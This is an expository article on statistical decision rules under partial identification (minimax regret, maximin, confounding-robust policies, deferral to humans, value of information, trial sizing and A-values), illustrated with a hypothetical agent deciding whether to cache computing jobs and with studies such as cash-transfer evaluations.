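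The new framework also covers bounds whose two ends move at different rates as the estimate changes. With a tax, for example, the loss to consumers depends on the unobserved shape of demand between the old and new prices, and the upper and lower limits on that loss respond differently to the quantity sold after the tax. A threshold still separates acting on the estimate from dividing, but the cutoff for acting need not be zero.

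Montiel Olea and colleagues also apply the method to trials with missing results. If a fault lost the outcomes of 10% of cached jobs and 10% of uncached ones, k would be the average of the two shares, 0.10. When there is so much data that sampling error is tiny compared with k, they recommend putting the estimated bounds into Manski's rule. A cache agent with 10,000 logged jobs has enough data for this, so it can cache 56% of jobs without further refinement.

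### Learning from divided treatment

If the agent picks the 56% of jobs at random, it also runs an experiment. It can then compare cached with uncached jobs to estimate the effect, which it could not do from the logs.

Treating every job alike reveals less than dividing the jobs between caching and not caching. Suppose the agent is in the world of light and heavy jobs, where the cache lowers the success rate from 70% to 65%. If the agent cached everything, it would eventually learn the 65%, but it would still know only that the rate without the cache was between 36% and 76%, which puts the effect between −0.11 and 0.29. If it cached nothing, it would learn the 70%, and the effect would lie between −0.38 and 0.22. In both cases the sign of the effect would remain unknown. If it divided the jobs, it would learn both rates, provided that incoming jobs resembled those in the logs. Manski, in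 *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, counts the lost opportunity to learn about innovations as a cost of institutions that favor existing policy.

Manski calls the repeated use of his rule on successive groups "adaptive diversification". In his example, a school district considers adding a summer programme before high school. Under the existing curriculum, students complete an average of 2.7 grades in four years. The average with the programme could be anything from 0 to 4, so the rule assigns (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5%, of students to it. A year later, 90% of those students have completed their first grade. Their eventual average must now be between 0.9 and 3.9, so the rule assigns 40% of the next group to the programme. The share rises to 50% and then 70% as more results arrive, and reaches 100% when the average turns out to be 3.1.

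This approach differs from an ordinary trial in three ways. Participants come from the whole population that the policy will affect, whereas medical trials rely on volunteers. The planner tracks the outcome that matters instead of an early substitute such as a test score. And each group receives the allocation that minimizes its own largest possible regret, so no group makes a sacrifice for later ones.

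The last feature is also a weakness, because the rule ignores how useful the evidence will be later and can stop collecting it too soon. After 1,000 jobs, 560 of them cached, the agent would have an estimate with a standard error of about 0.03. Because it assigned the cache at random, k would now be zero, and under minimax regret it would follow the sign of the estimate from then on. If the true effect were −0.05, the agent would have roughly a 5% chance of turning the cache on for all later jobs. Manski's school example avoids the problem by leaving out sampling error.

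### Equal treatment and actions that cannot be divided

Dividing means treating identical cases differently. That hardly matters for anonymous computing jobs, but it could if each job belonged to a paying customer, and it matters a great deal for patients or students. Manski replies that random assignment treats people equally beforehand, since everyone has the same chance of each treatment. Societies already accept this for tax audits, jury service and clinical trials. He acknowledges that the law usually requires identical people to receive the same treatment, and that a society may insist on this and give up the benefits of dividing.

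A ban on dividing the risk would not necessarily lead to a sensible rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that an agent could formally comply by using irrelevant variation in its data in place of a coin toss. Such a rule would come close to the same guarantee, but it might cache everything at one estimate and nothing at a slightly higher one. They see little value in such rules.

Some actions cannot be divided. An agent deciding whether to migrate its only database cannot limit its risk by migrating 56% of it. It could toss a weighted coin instead, and if the bounds were the same, its largest expected regret would still be 0.246. But the coin spreads the risk only in expectation, and the agent could still suffer the full loss of 0.44 or 0.56.

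Dividing the risk can also fail when cases affect one another. The calculations above assume that caching a share a of jobs changes the success rate by exactly aθ. If cached jobs take memory from uncached ones, that assumption is wrong, and comparing the two groups no longer shows what would happen if the agent cached every job. Manski gives the example of carbon emissions, where a government could regulate firms differently but all the firms share one climate.

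Fixed costs have a similar effect. Manski's *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (2008) finds that when the best policy is uncertain, the minimax-regret allocation is always fractional unless fixed costs are large or there are moral objections to dividing. Suppose setting up the cache has a fixed cost equivalent to lowering the success rate by F, however many jobs use it. The earlier calculation then gives a cached share of 0.56 − F and a largest regret of 0.56(0.44 + F). Leaving the cache off has a largest regret of 0.56 − F, so dividing is better only if F is below about 0.20. If F is 0.10, the agent would cache 46% of jobs.

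### How wide to draw the bounds

The most serious difficulty is that the recommended share depends on the agent's bounds, so an agent that adopts minimax regret to avoid defending a prior still has to defend its bounds. With no assumptions, it caches 56% of jobs. With the two-cluster instrument, the bounds on the effect are −0.08 and 0.32, so it caches 80% and its largest regret is only 0.064. With the limit on confounding set at c = 0.05, the effect is between 0.06 and 0.36, so it caches every job.

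Widening the bounds around a fixed midpoint moves the share towards one half, so the evidence has less influence. Qiu and Stoye show this with a subsidy for college students in Colombia, where the decision is whether to raise the qualifying ability score by 38 points. Evidence from students near the old cutoff suggests that raising it would lose about $6,400 for each student affected. How well that evidence applies to students further from the cutoff depends on how quickly the subsidy's effect can change with ability. Qiu and Stoye assume three rates of change, a choice they describe as ad hoc. With these rates, k is about $4,100, $8,200 and $12,200, and the rule raises the cutoff with probability 0, 11% and 24% respectively.

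The extreme points can be hard to believe. θ can equal −0.44 only if every job that ran without the cache would have failed with it, and every job that ran with the cache would have succeeded without it. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, reports that critics often raise this objection to worst-case methods. Opocher adds that when the data are random, the guarantee applies to the procedure averaged over possible samples, not to the particular recommendation it produces. An agent with good reasons to rule out the extremes can use narrower bounds, but those reasons have to come from outside the logs.

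The best rule also depends on how the agent measures regret. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) squares each regret before averaging over possible samples, which penalizes rules that occasionally go badly wrong. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) applies the idea to unidentified effects and finds that the optimal rule always divides, however narrow the bounds, so the threshold at 1.25σ disappears. If the cache's bounds are known exactly, squaring changes nothing, because caching 56% of jobs still equalizes the regret in the two worst cases. But after the trial on the spare cluster, an agent that took k to be 0.05 would cache every job or none if it averaged plain regrets, and a share of the jobs if it averaged squared regrets.

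## The case for refusing until the effect is known

The rules in the last two sections can turn the cache on even though it might do harm. On a more cautious view, a system should not act until someone has shown that the action helps. Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, notes that when the bounds on a treatment's effect include zero, most applied researchers would keep the standard of care and wait for more conclusive studies.

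One reason to refuse is that people know how well existing practice works. When engineers choose which jobs to cache, 68% of jobs succeed. If the agent cached every job, the success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 92%. Another reason is responsibility, because if the agent turns the cache on and more jobs fail, the company can trace the extra failures to that decision. Finally, an engineer who misjudges a job may lose that job, but an automated rule that wrongly turns the cache on repeats the mistake on every job it handles.

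Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, argue that in medicine it is unacceptable to replace current care with a policy that might do more harm. Their main example is hormone replacement therapy. An observational study suggested that the therapy cut coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but researchers had to stop the hormone arm of the parallel clinical trial early because heart disease had risen dangerously.

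Even a known average gain may not satisfy someone who wants to avoid harm. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) argues that maximizing average welfare is not always enough where individual safety matters, and aims to control the rate of harm instead. Suppose a perfect trial showed that the cache raises the success rate from 60% to 70%. That gain could arise if the cache harmed no jobs, or if it ruined 30% of all jobs and rescued another 40%.

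### Maximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The success rate could be as low as 0.32 with the cache on for every job and as low as 0.36 with it off, so an agent using maximin leaves the cache off.

This follows from the bounds, and maximin does not inherently favor existing practice. The two lower bounds are the share of all logged jobs that used the cache and succeeded and the share that ran without it and succeeded, so they depend on how often the engineers used the cache. If the engineers had cached more than about 43% of jobs, with the same success rates, the maximin choice would have been to turn the cache on everywhere.

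The choice depends on more than the range of the effect. Cui illustrates this with a slot machine that has two arms, one paying between 0.1 and 0.8 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. Someone who saw only the range of the difference between them would probably pull the first arm, but the second has the better worst case. The cache is similar, since the midpoint of its effect is positive but its worst case is lower than the alternative's.

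For healthcare, Cui lists a separate rule that keeps the standard of care unless the lower bound on the new treatment's effect is above zero. This rule and maximin lead to different choices in the earlier two-cluster example. Maximin would turn the cache on, because the success rate was at least 0.56 with it and at least 0.54 without it. The healthcare rule would leave the cache off, because turning it on could lower the success rate by eight percentage points.

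Both calculations treat "off" as the fallback, but its outcome is uncertain too, because nobody has observed what happens when every job runs uncached. The known status quo is the engineers' mixed practice. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) likewise defines the current standard of care as what decision-makers actually do, not as a policy of never treating. If the agent can leave the engineers in charge, the maximin choice is to do so, because their 68% success rate is far above either floor. Turning the cache off everywhere would itself be a change, and if the cache adds 20 points, that change would reduce the success rate from 68% to 60%.

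### When no evidence is enough

So far the agent has compared worst cases after looking at the logs, but statistical decision theory usually evaluates a rule before the data arrive. A rule specifies what to do for every possible dataset, and maximin ranks rules by their lowest expected outcome across all possible worlds. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, with normally distributed data, keeping the status quo regardless of the data is optimal under maximin. Their main condition is that the status quo's worst outcome is as bad among the worlds where the new policy does not help as it is across all worlds. This always holds if the status quo's outcome is known and the new policy might not help.

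Suppose the agent knows that 70% of jobs succeed without the cache. Always refusing to turn the cache on guarantees an expected success rate of 70%. Any rule that sometimes turns it on might do so when the cache is harmful, so the rule's worst-case expected success rate is below 70%.

If the agent tests 100 cached and 100 uncached live jobs and follows the result, its expected loss from wrongly turning the cache on is at most about one percentage point. With a million jobs in each group, the limit falls to about a hundredth of a point. Under maximin, the agent should still refuse, even though the cache might add as much as 30 points.

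Savage and Manski both criticized maximin for this extreme pessimism. Making the status quo uncertain does not necessarily help, because, as Montiel Olea and colleagues note, if the outcomes of both options are unknown and could be arbitrarily bad, typically every rule is maximin and the criterion gives no guidance.

*Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) describes a less extreme version, which judges a rule by a quantile of its results across possible samples instead of their mean. If the agent uses the fifth percentile, a rule that wrongly turns the cache on in fewer than 5% of samples can do as well as always refusing, so the agent can act when the evidence is strong.

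### Putting a price on refusal

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, should decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) sets out a version in which each refusal has a fixed penalty, and the classifier should refuse when its best guess has a higher expected penalty. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that if the penalty is 1 for a mistake and c for a refusal, a classifier with two categories should refuse when the probability of the first category is between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it answers only when it is more than 80% sure.

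The cache agent could apply this rule to decide whether the cache helps. The probability that it helps is 56% under the uniform prior and about 31% under the pessimistic triangular prior. With c = 0.2, the agent would abstain under either prior. With c = 0.35, it would still abstain under the uniform prior, but under the triangular prior it would conclude that the cache does harm. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which it considers impossible in practice. When an effect is unidentified, the probabilities depend partly on a prior that more logs cannot correct.

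Abstaining also has different consequences for a classifier and an agent. A classifier that abstains can pass the case to someone else at a roughly fixed loss. An agent that abstains by leaving the cache off gets the same result as one that has decided against the cache. If the cache would have helped, the loss from abstaining is the missed benefit, which is unknown.

### Improving on a baseline despite hidden confounding

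Kallus and Zhou developed a method that departs from a baseline policy only if the change would improve on it under every permitted pattern of hidden confounding. The user sets a number, Γ, that limits how much unrecorded factors could multiply or divide the odds that a case received its treatment. Setting Γ to 1 assumes no hidden confounding, and an infinite Γ sets no limit on it.

The method reweights the records. If a case with certain recorded features had probability e of receiving the treatment it got, it normally represents 1/e cases. With hidden confounding, its weight W could be anywhere in the range

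1 + (1/e − 1)/Γ ≤ W ≤ 1 + Γ(1/e − 1)

For each candidate policy, the method finds the permitted weights that make it look worst relative to the baseline, then selects the policy with the best worst case. The baseline scores zero against itself, so another policy can beat it only by improving on it for every permitted set of weights.

The engineers cached 40% of jobs, so each cached job normally represents 2.5 jobs. With Γ = 2, its weight could be between 1.75 and 4. The worst case for the cache gives low weights to cached jobs that succeeded and high weights to those that failed, and the reverse for uncached jobs. With "off" as the baseline, Kallus and Zhou's formula turns the cache on for every job if Γ is below about 1.63 and leaves it off otherwise.

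That limit is slightly too cautious because it allows worst-case weights that don't add up to the actual number of jobs. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses the tightest bounds that the assumption allows, which would raise the limit to 2 for the cache. At Γ = 2, the logs are consistent with the cache having no effect and the engineers having picked jobs that were more likely to succeed.

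Kallus and Zhou prove that if Γ covers the real confounding, the chosen policy is, with high probability, no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records. If Γ is set too low, the policy can be worse than the baseline. In the example of light and heavy jobs, the true value is about 2.7, and an agent that assumed 1.5 would cache every job and lower the success rate by five points.

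Kallus and Zhou suggest choosing Γ by leaving out each recorded feature in turn and measuring how much the odds of treatment change. For most features other than age in the hormone data, this changed the odds by a factor of between 0.8 and 1.2. The cache agent cannot make this comparison because its logs contain no features of the jobs.

The choice of baseline also affects the result. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) distinguishes maximizing the worst-case outcome from maximizing the worst-case gain over a baseline, and notes that the two agree when there is no hidden confounding. When there is, they can differ, as maximin and the healthcare rule did in the two-cluster example.

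### Abstaining where good policies disagree

In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) let a policy choose treatment, no treatment or abstention for each case. When it abstains, it receives the average of the outcomes with and without treatment (the expected result of deciding by coin toss) plus a small bonus p. If p is two percentage points, abstaining scores higher than even the correct choice whenever the treatment changes the outcome by less than four points in either direction.

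The algorithm decides where to abstain in four steps:

1. Split the records in half and use the first half to find the policy with the best estimated result.
2. Collect the other policies whose results are so close that the data cannot clearly separate them from the best.
3. For each of these, create a version that abstains wherever it disagrees with the best policy.
4. Use the second half of the records, with the bonus included, to choose among these versions.

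With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy falls short of the best policy that never abstains by at most a constant times

(d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (p n κ²)

Here d measures how complex the permitted policies are, and κ is the smallest probability that any case could have had of receiving either option. For large n, ten times as many records cut this limit almost tenfold, while an ordinary guarantee, which shrinks roughly with 1/√n, would improve about threefold. But the faster rate depends on counting the bonus as part of the result. If the bonus is worth nothing and a coin toss replaces each abstention, the guarantee returns to the slower rate.

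The algorithm does not solve the cache agent's problem, because it assumes no hidden confounding. It abstains when it has too few records to choose between policies, and more records of the same kind can make that choice possible. With enough records, it would treat the 20-point gap as conclusive and cache every job, even in the world where caching every job does harm.

Sawarni and colleagues also describe a version designed to improve on a baseline policy. It replaces each abstention with the baseline's choice, then tests the combined policy on fresh records. It adopts the combined policy only if a lower confidence bound on the improvement is above zero. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, it kept the rate of wrongly adopting a policy at or below 5%. With 1,000 or more records, it found improvements more often than the alternatives did. These simulations, too, had no hidden confounding.

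### Deferring to a human

An agent can also refuse by handing the decision to a person. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) proposes withholding a recommendation when the estimated range for a patient's treatment effect, widened to allow for hidden confounding, includes zero. In a test with one hidden confounder, the error rate fell as the system deferred more cases. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) suggests a similar rule and advises users to vary how much uncertainty they accept and watch what share of patients the system defers. A low error rate on the remaining patients does not show that the deferred patients did well, because their outcomes depend on who decides for them.

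Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, show how a human can do better than an algorithm. In their example, restated as gains, half of cases gain 2 with treatment and nothing without it. The other half gain nothing with treatment and 1 without it. The human can partly tell the two groups apart and treats 80% of the first and 20% of the second, for an average gain of 1.2, whereas treating everyone would average 1. But the treated cases in the records gained 1.6 on average, because the human chose them well, so an algorithm that ignored confounding would wrongly treat everyone. Gao and Yin's method instead assumes the worst case. With Γ = 4, the worst case for treating everyone is an average gain of 1, below the human's 1.2, so the method leaves the decision to the human.

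Their method can also include a penalty for using the human's time. In the cache example, the engineers' 68% success rate is 32 points above the highest rate the agent can guarantee with a blanket policy. On a worst-case view, using the engineers would therefore be justified for a penalty of up to 32 successful jobs per hundred.

Whether the engineers deserve this trust depends on what they know. The earlier formula for the cache's effect, with its unknown success rates q₀ and q₁, is equivalent to

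θ = 0.4(0.8 − q₀) + 0.6(q₁ − 0.6)

The first bracket is the cache's effect on the jobs the engineers picked, and the second is its effect on the jobs they passed over. Their judgment beats both blanket policies only if the first is positive and the second is negative. Neither world from the first section meets that condition. In the world where they chose at random, caching everything would have raised the success rate to 80%. In the world where they chose by size, the cache harmed light and heavy jobs equally, and turning it off would have raised the rate to 70%. There, the engineers knew each job's size, which the logs omit, but they could use it only to predict which jobs would succeed, not which ones the cache would help.

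When humans know something useful, an algorithm may learn from their choices. *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (2022) shows that a previous decision-maker's recommendation can carry information about an unmeasured confounder. Laurendeau and colleagues point out that doctors can outperform even a rule learned from a perfect randomised trial, because they see and hear cues that the trial didn't record. Laurendeau and colleagues also prove that, in some cases, the best rule is to do the opposite of what the human intended.

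Using intentions this way requires recording them, which becomes harder once an algorithm makes the decisions. People who can't act on their choice have little reason to consider or report it carefully. Laurendeau and colleagues therefore propose that humans decide up to a certain point, which can differ between patients, and that an algorithm decides after that.

### Missed benefits

Kallus and Zhou's own tests show that caution can mean missing benefits. They learned policies from observational data on 48,458 women and evaluated them on a clinical trial of 13,594. They measured the outcome as blood pressure, adding a hypothetical credit for the hormones' other benefits. When the credit was small, their method avoided the harm ordinary methods did, but could not improve on treating no one. With a moderate credit, ordinary methods still did harm, while theirs found improvements for some values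 of Γ. With a large credit, ordinary methods did better, because the cautious policies too often left women untreated.

Cui gives an example in which an action raises the chance of success by 20 points in each of two groups, and there is no hidden confounding. An analyst who worries about confounding anyway uses an instrument to calculate bounds on the effect that include zero for both groups. Applying minimax regret to each group separately then wrongly denies the action to one group. The healthcare rule does worse because it denies the action to everyone.

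Such refusals could be very common. Cui also applied bounds to data on 3,010 young men to ask who would earn more by continuing their education after high school. The bounds on the effect excluded zero for only 368 of them, so a system that required a known sign would give no advice to about 88% of the men.

The argument from repetition also applies to refusal. If the cache would help, an automated policy of leaving it off loses jobs for as long as the policy lasts. The company is less likely to notice these losses, because it can't tell from its logs which uncached jobs the cache would have saved. A policy of waiting until the effect is known can therefore last indefinitely unless someone collects a different kind of data.

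## The case for experimenting when the evidence is worth its price

The agent can collect a different kind of data by running a randomised trial. Someone has to set up the trial and check the results, and half of its jobs run under the worse setting. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, showed how to weigh such drawbacks against the expected benefit of a better-informed decision.

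### What information is worth

Their method starts from the results a trial might produce. For each possible result z, the decision-maker works out which option would then be best and how much it would be worth. Averaging these values over all possible results, and subtracting the value of the best option available now, gives the value of sample information:

E_z[max_a E(u(a, θ) | z)] − max_a E[u(a, θ)]

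Here u(a, θ) is the value of option a if the true effect is θ. If the trial would reveal θ exactly, the same calculation gives the value of perfect information, which is an upper limit on the value of any trial.

An agent with the uniform prior over −0.44 to 0.56 would cache every job now and expect to gain 0.06 successes per job. If it could learn θ first, it would cache only when θ was positive, and its expected gain would be

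E[max(θ, 0)] = ∫₀^0.56 θ dθ = 0.56²/2 = 0.1568

Perfect information is therefore worth 0.1568 − 0.06 = 0.0968 successes per future job. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains that information has value only if it changes the decision, which offers a quick check. This agent would change its decision only if the cache did harm. The probability of harm is 44% and the average harm in those cases is 0.22, so multiplying them gives 0.0968 again.

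The agent with the pessimistic triangular prior would leave the cache off, so it benefits from information only if the cache helps. Its prior gives about a 31% chance that the cache helps, with an average gain of 0.187 when it does, so perfect information is worth about 0.059 per job.

To subtract the loss from running a trial from the trial's value, the decision-maker has to measure both in the same unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug. If the director cares mainly about the number of patients cured, cures lost or gained during a trial are also a natural measure of the loss from running it. For the cache, the unit is successful jobs.

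Leaving aside its cost, a trial never has negative value for an agent with a single prior, because the agent can ignore the result. This does not hold for every decision rule in the earlier sections. In Lim's example, the prospect of a study looked harmful to an agent with a set of priors. The version of maximin that evaluates rules before the data arrive can recommend refusing the action whatever a trial finds, in which case the trial has no value under that rule.

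### How large a trial to run

Suppose the agent tests n cached and n uncached jobs, then follows the sign of the difference for the N jobs that come afterwards. The outcome of a single job has a variance of at most 1/4, so the estimated difference between the two arms has a variance σ² of at most 1/(4n) + 1/(4n) = 1/(2n). If the true effect is θ, the agent gets the sign wrong with probability Φ(−|θ|/σ) and then loses |θ| on each future job. The uniform prior has a density of 1 on both sides of zero, so the average loss is approximately

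2 ∫₀^∞ θ Φ(−θ/σ) dθ = σ²/2 = 1/(4n)

The loss falls quickly as n grows because a trial seldom misjudges a large effect, and misjudging a small one does little damage.

Let each trial job cost the equivalent of one success, on top of the N jobs that follow. The agent should then choose n to minimize

N/(4n) + 2n

The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, at n = √(N/8). For 10,000 future jobs, that is about 35 jobs per arm. The table compares this plan with caching every job from the start, measured in successful jobs.

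| Future jobs | Trial jobs per arm | Value of perfect information | Trial cost plus remaining error | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 97 | 45 | 52 |
| 10,000 | 35 | 968 | 141 | 827 |
| 1,000,000 | 354 | 96,800 | 1,414 | 95,386 |

Increasing the number of future jobs a hundredfold justifies a trial only ten times as large. The formula implies that a trial is not worthwhile below about 213 future jobs. It is a poor approximation there, because the trial would have only five jobs per arm and its noise would be nearly as large as the range of possible effects. If the noise were normally distributed, the formula would overstate the remaining loss by about a quarter, so the true threshold is somewhat lower. At 35 jobs per arm, this error is negligible.

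The calculation also fails if the prior is not smooth around zero. If the agent's prior included only the two worlds from the first section, with effects of +0.20 and −0.05 and equal odds, perfect information would be worth just 0.025 per job, and 1/(4n) would not describe the agent's remaining error. The result is also an average over the prior. If the true effect is −0.05, a trial with 35 jobs per arm gives an estimate with the wrong sign about a third of the time.

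The exact size of the trial matters little, since halving or doubling the ideal size raises the combined loss from 141 successes to 177. The choice of prior also matters little. The triangular prior has a density of 1.12 at zero, which raises the best size from 35 jobs per arm to 37. The two agents disagree about whether to turn the cache on today, and more logs would not resolve their disagreement, but they would run nearly the same trial and then usually make the same decision.

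An agent with no prior can choose the trial's size by minimax regret, which means making its largest possible regret as small as it can. *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments* (2024) notes that when such an agent follows the sign of an estimate with normally distributed error, its largest regret is proportional to the standard error. The constant is about 0.17. With N future jobs and n trial jobs per arm, the agent therefore minimizes 0.17N/√(2n) + 2n. For 10,000 future jobs, this gives about 45 jobs per arm and a largest regret of about 270 successes, including the 2n term for the trial. Without a trial, caching 56% of jobs could only guarantee a regret of no more than 2,464 successes.

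Without a prior, the ideal trial size grows with the two-thirds power of N instead of the square root. That paper's rule for dividing a trial among groups uses the same power. If outcomes are equally variable in all groups, a group eight times as large as another gets four times as many trial cases.

### Testing for profit instead of significance

The fixed loss of one success per trial job is an assumption. In an online test, the main loss may come from giving half the participants the worse option. With the uniform prior, the average size of the effect is about 0.25, so a trial with n jobs per arm loses about 0.25n successes. The best trial size then rises from 35 to about 99 jobs per arm.

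Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, solve this version of the problem for marketers, who test two emails or web pages on some customers and then give the winner to everyone else. They assume that the true average results of the two options come from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ, and that individual customers vary around those averages with standard deviation s. If N is the total number of customers, including those in the test, the most profitable size for each group is

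n* = √[(N/4)(s/σ)² + ((3/4)(s/σ)²)²] − (3/4)(s/σ)²

For the cache, s is about 0.5. If σ is 0.204, the effect has the same spread as under the uniform prior, and the formula gives 118 jobs per arm, close to the 99 from the rougher calculation. Most of the difference arises because a normal prior puts more probability near zero than a uniform one. In both calculations, the number of jobs per arm grows roughly with √N.

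Conventional tests are much larger. Their designers choose a sample big enough to detect a given difference with a given probability, usually 80%, while limiting false alarms to 5%. They do not account for the number of people the decision will later affect. Raiffa and Schlaifer complained that in most statistical practice, people treat conventional cutoffs such as 5% with "superstitious awe", much as they treat the number 13.

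Feit and Berman estimated priors from 2,101 past website tests and planned a test for a site expecting 100,000 visitors. Their formula assigns 2,284 visitors to each group, while a conventional test designed to detect a 2% improvement needs 18,468 per group. The smaller test picks the worse page 10% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the larger one, but the two pages usually differ little when this happens. The smaller test still produces 476 more clicks overall because more visitors see the winning page.

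The gap is larger when outcomes are noisy. For an online advertising campaign aimed at a million customers, the formula gives a test size of 11,391 people per group. A conventional test would need about 4.8 million per group, more than the whole audience. But these gains depend on the prior. The advertising data did not include the ads' effects, so Feit and Berman assumed that the ads broke even on average.

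Feit and Berman also compared their test with Thompson sampling, which keeps adjusting how many visitors see each page as results arrive. Thompson sampling gained 136 more clicks than their test in the website example. They consider the simpler test a reasonable alternative when continual adjustment would be hard to run.

### Stopping when the evidence is clear

A trial of fixed size collects the same number of observations even if the answer becomes obvious early. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed an alternative in which the experimenter decides after every observation whether to stop. To choose between two precisely stated hypotheses, Wald tracked the ratio of their likelihoods and stopped when it became large or small enough. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), which applies sequential testing to robot policies, cites the proof by Wald and Jacob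 Wolfowitz that no other test with the same limits on both kinds of error needs fewer observations on average.

Li and Liu (2026), in *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling*, show how much it can help to decide when to stop as the evidence comes in. Someone has to guess which of two equally likely states is true, and can buy labels that are each correct 75% of the time. Buying 20 labels and going with the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time. If the buyer instead stops when one answer leads by about ten labels, they buy fewer labels in clear cases and more in unclear ones. They still buy 20 on average, but the error rate falls to 0.0017%.

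Stopping early can also change which source of evidence is better. Li and Liu's second source leaves 90% of its labels blank, but the rest are 99.9% accurate. With exactly 20 labels, its error rate is 6.1%, because all 20 are sometimes blank. With flexible stopping, its error rate is 0.0005%, which is lower than the first source's.

For the cache, the agent could track how many more successes one arm has than the other. Adusumilli (2023), in *Optimal tests following sequential experiments*, describes an earlier result for choosing between two treatments when each observation has a cost. The minimax-optimal plan keeps the proportions of the two treatments fixed and stops when the average difference in outcomes, multiplied by the number of observations, passes a threshold. The trial therefore ends early only if the difference is large, though a small difference can end it after many jobs. This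 rule works for jobs that finish in seconds but is harder to apply to a study that takes a year to report, where the choice is whether to pay for another whole study.

### A break-even price for another study

*When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) analyses that choice. A first study gives an estimate X₁ of a policy's effect Δ, with standard error s₁. The decision-maker can adopt the policy, reject it, or defer and pay c for a second study with standard error s₂, after which they must adopt or reject. Deferring carries a penalty, as declining to answer does in Chow's rule for classifiers (covered in the previous section), but here the penalty is the cost of the second study rather than an arbitrary number.

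A wrong final decision has a regret of |Δ|, and deferring adds c. Epanomeritakis and Viviano prove that the rule with the smallest largest expected regret has three parts:

- adopt the policy if X₁/s₁ is at least τ;
- reject it if X₁/s₁ is at most −τ;
- run the second study if X₁/s₁ is in between.

After a second study, the decision-maker averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one, and follows the sign of the average. To find τ, write d for the true effect divided by s₁, and w for s₂/s₁. The best threshold minimizes the largest value, over all d ≥ 0, of

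d Φ(−τ − d) + d ∫₋τ^τ Φ(−wx − d/w) φ(x − d) dx + (c/s₁)[Φ(τ − d) − Φ(−τ − d)]

where φ is the normal density. The first term is the expected loss from a wrong decision made immediately, and the second is the loss from a wrong decision after both studies. The third is the cost of the second study multiplied by the chance of running it. Negative effects give the same values by symmetry.

A more expensive study lowers τ, so the decision-maker settles for weaker evidence. If the second study is as precise as the first, τ is 0.88 when c is 2.5% of s₁ and 0.27 when it is 10%. At 25%, τ is zero, and the decision-maker should follow the sign of the first estimate.

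The abstention value, or A-value, reverses this calculation by taking the estimate as given and finding the value of c at which τ equals |X₁|/s₁. A second study is worth running only if it costs less than that. Suppose the agent tests 100 cached and 100 uncached live jobs and finds a gain of five percentage points, with a standard error of 6.6 points. The estimate is about 0.76 standard errors from zero, so the A-value is roughly 0.0022 successes per future job. Another trial of the same size, at one success per trial job, costs 200 successes. The agent should run it if more than about 90,000 jobs will follow, and otherwise turn the cache on now.

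Under the same model, the usual threshold for statistical significance, 1.96 standard errors, is right if a second study would be equally precise and c is only 0.15% of s₁. In the cache example, about two million jobs would have to follow before the agent should demand 1.96 standard errors. If the second study would reveal the effect exactly, 1.96 is right when c is about 7% of s₁. A fixed threshold of 1.96 therefore makes sense only when the loss from gathering more evidence is very small relative to what is at stake.

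An organization with several undecided policies and a limited research budget can rank the policies by A-value per dollar of research cost and fund follow-up studies in that order. Epanomeritakis and Viviano prove that, as the number of policies grows, the average regret of this method approaches the lowest that any method could guarantee with the same budget.

### Forty-two cash-transfer programmes

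Epanomeritakis and Viviano applied the A-value to evaluations of 42 programmes that gave poor households cash without conditions. They measured each programme's effect on monthly household consumption per $100 transferred. To convert the results to dollars, they assumed a $10 million rollout with effects lasting a year, and a follow-up study as precise as the original.

The median break-even cost was about $3,500, so for most programmes the existing evidence was strong enough that almost no follow-up study would repay its cost. The mean was much higher, at about $310,000, because programmes in Nepal, Kenya and Ghana accounted for about 90% of the total. Only three programmes merited a $500,000 follow-up, and the number was still three after deducting administrative costs equal to 24% of the transfers. The number ranged from two to seven across rollouts of $5 million to $20 million and study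 costs of $250,000 to $1 million.

The table shows why the A-value can conflict with both p-values and standard errors. A high p-value means the estimate is close to zero relative to its standard error. The figures exclude administrative costs.

| Programme | p-value | Standard error ($ per month) | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal | 0.92 | 37.3 | $6.8 million |
| Bangladesh | 0.28 | 10.6 | $198,000 |
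| Mexico | 0.99 | 0.4 | $105,000 |
| Kenya | 0.38 | 1.0 | $30,000 |
| Rwanda | 0.006 | 11.1 | $1,300 |

Rwanda's estimate is imprecise but so far from zero that a second study would be unlikely to reverse the decision. Kenya's p-value is less conclusive than Bangladesh's, but its smaller standard error limits the loss that a wrong decision could cause. The Kenyan figures are for one of the country's seven programmes.

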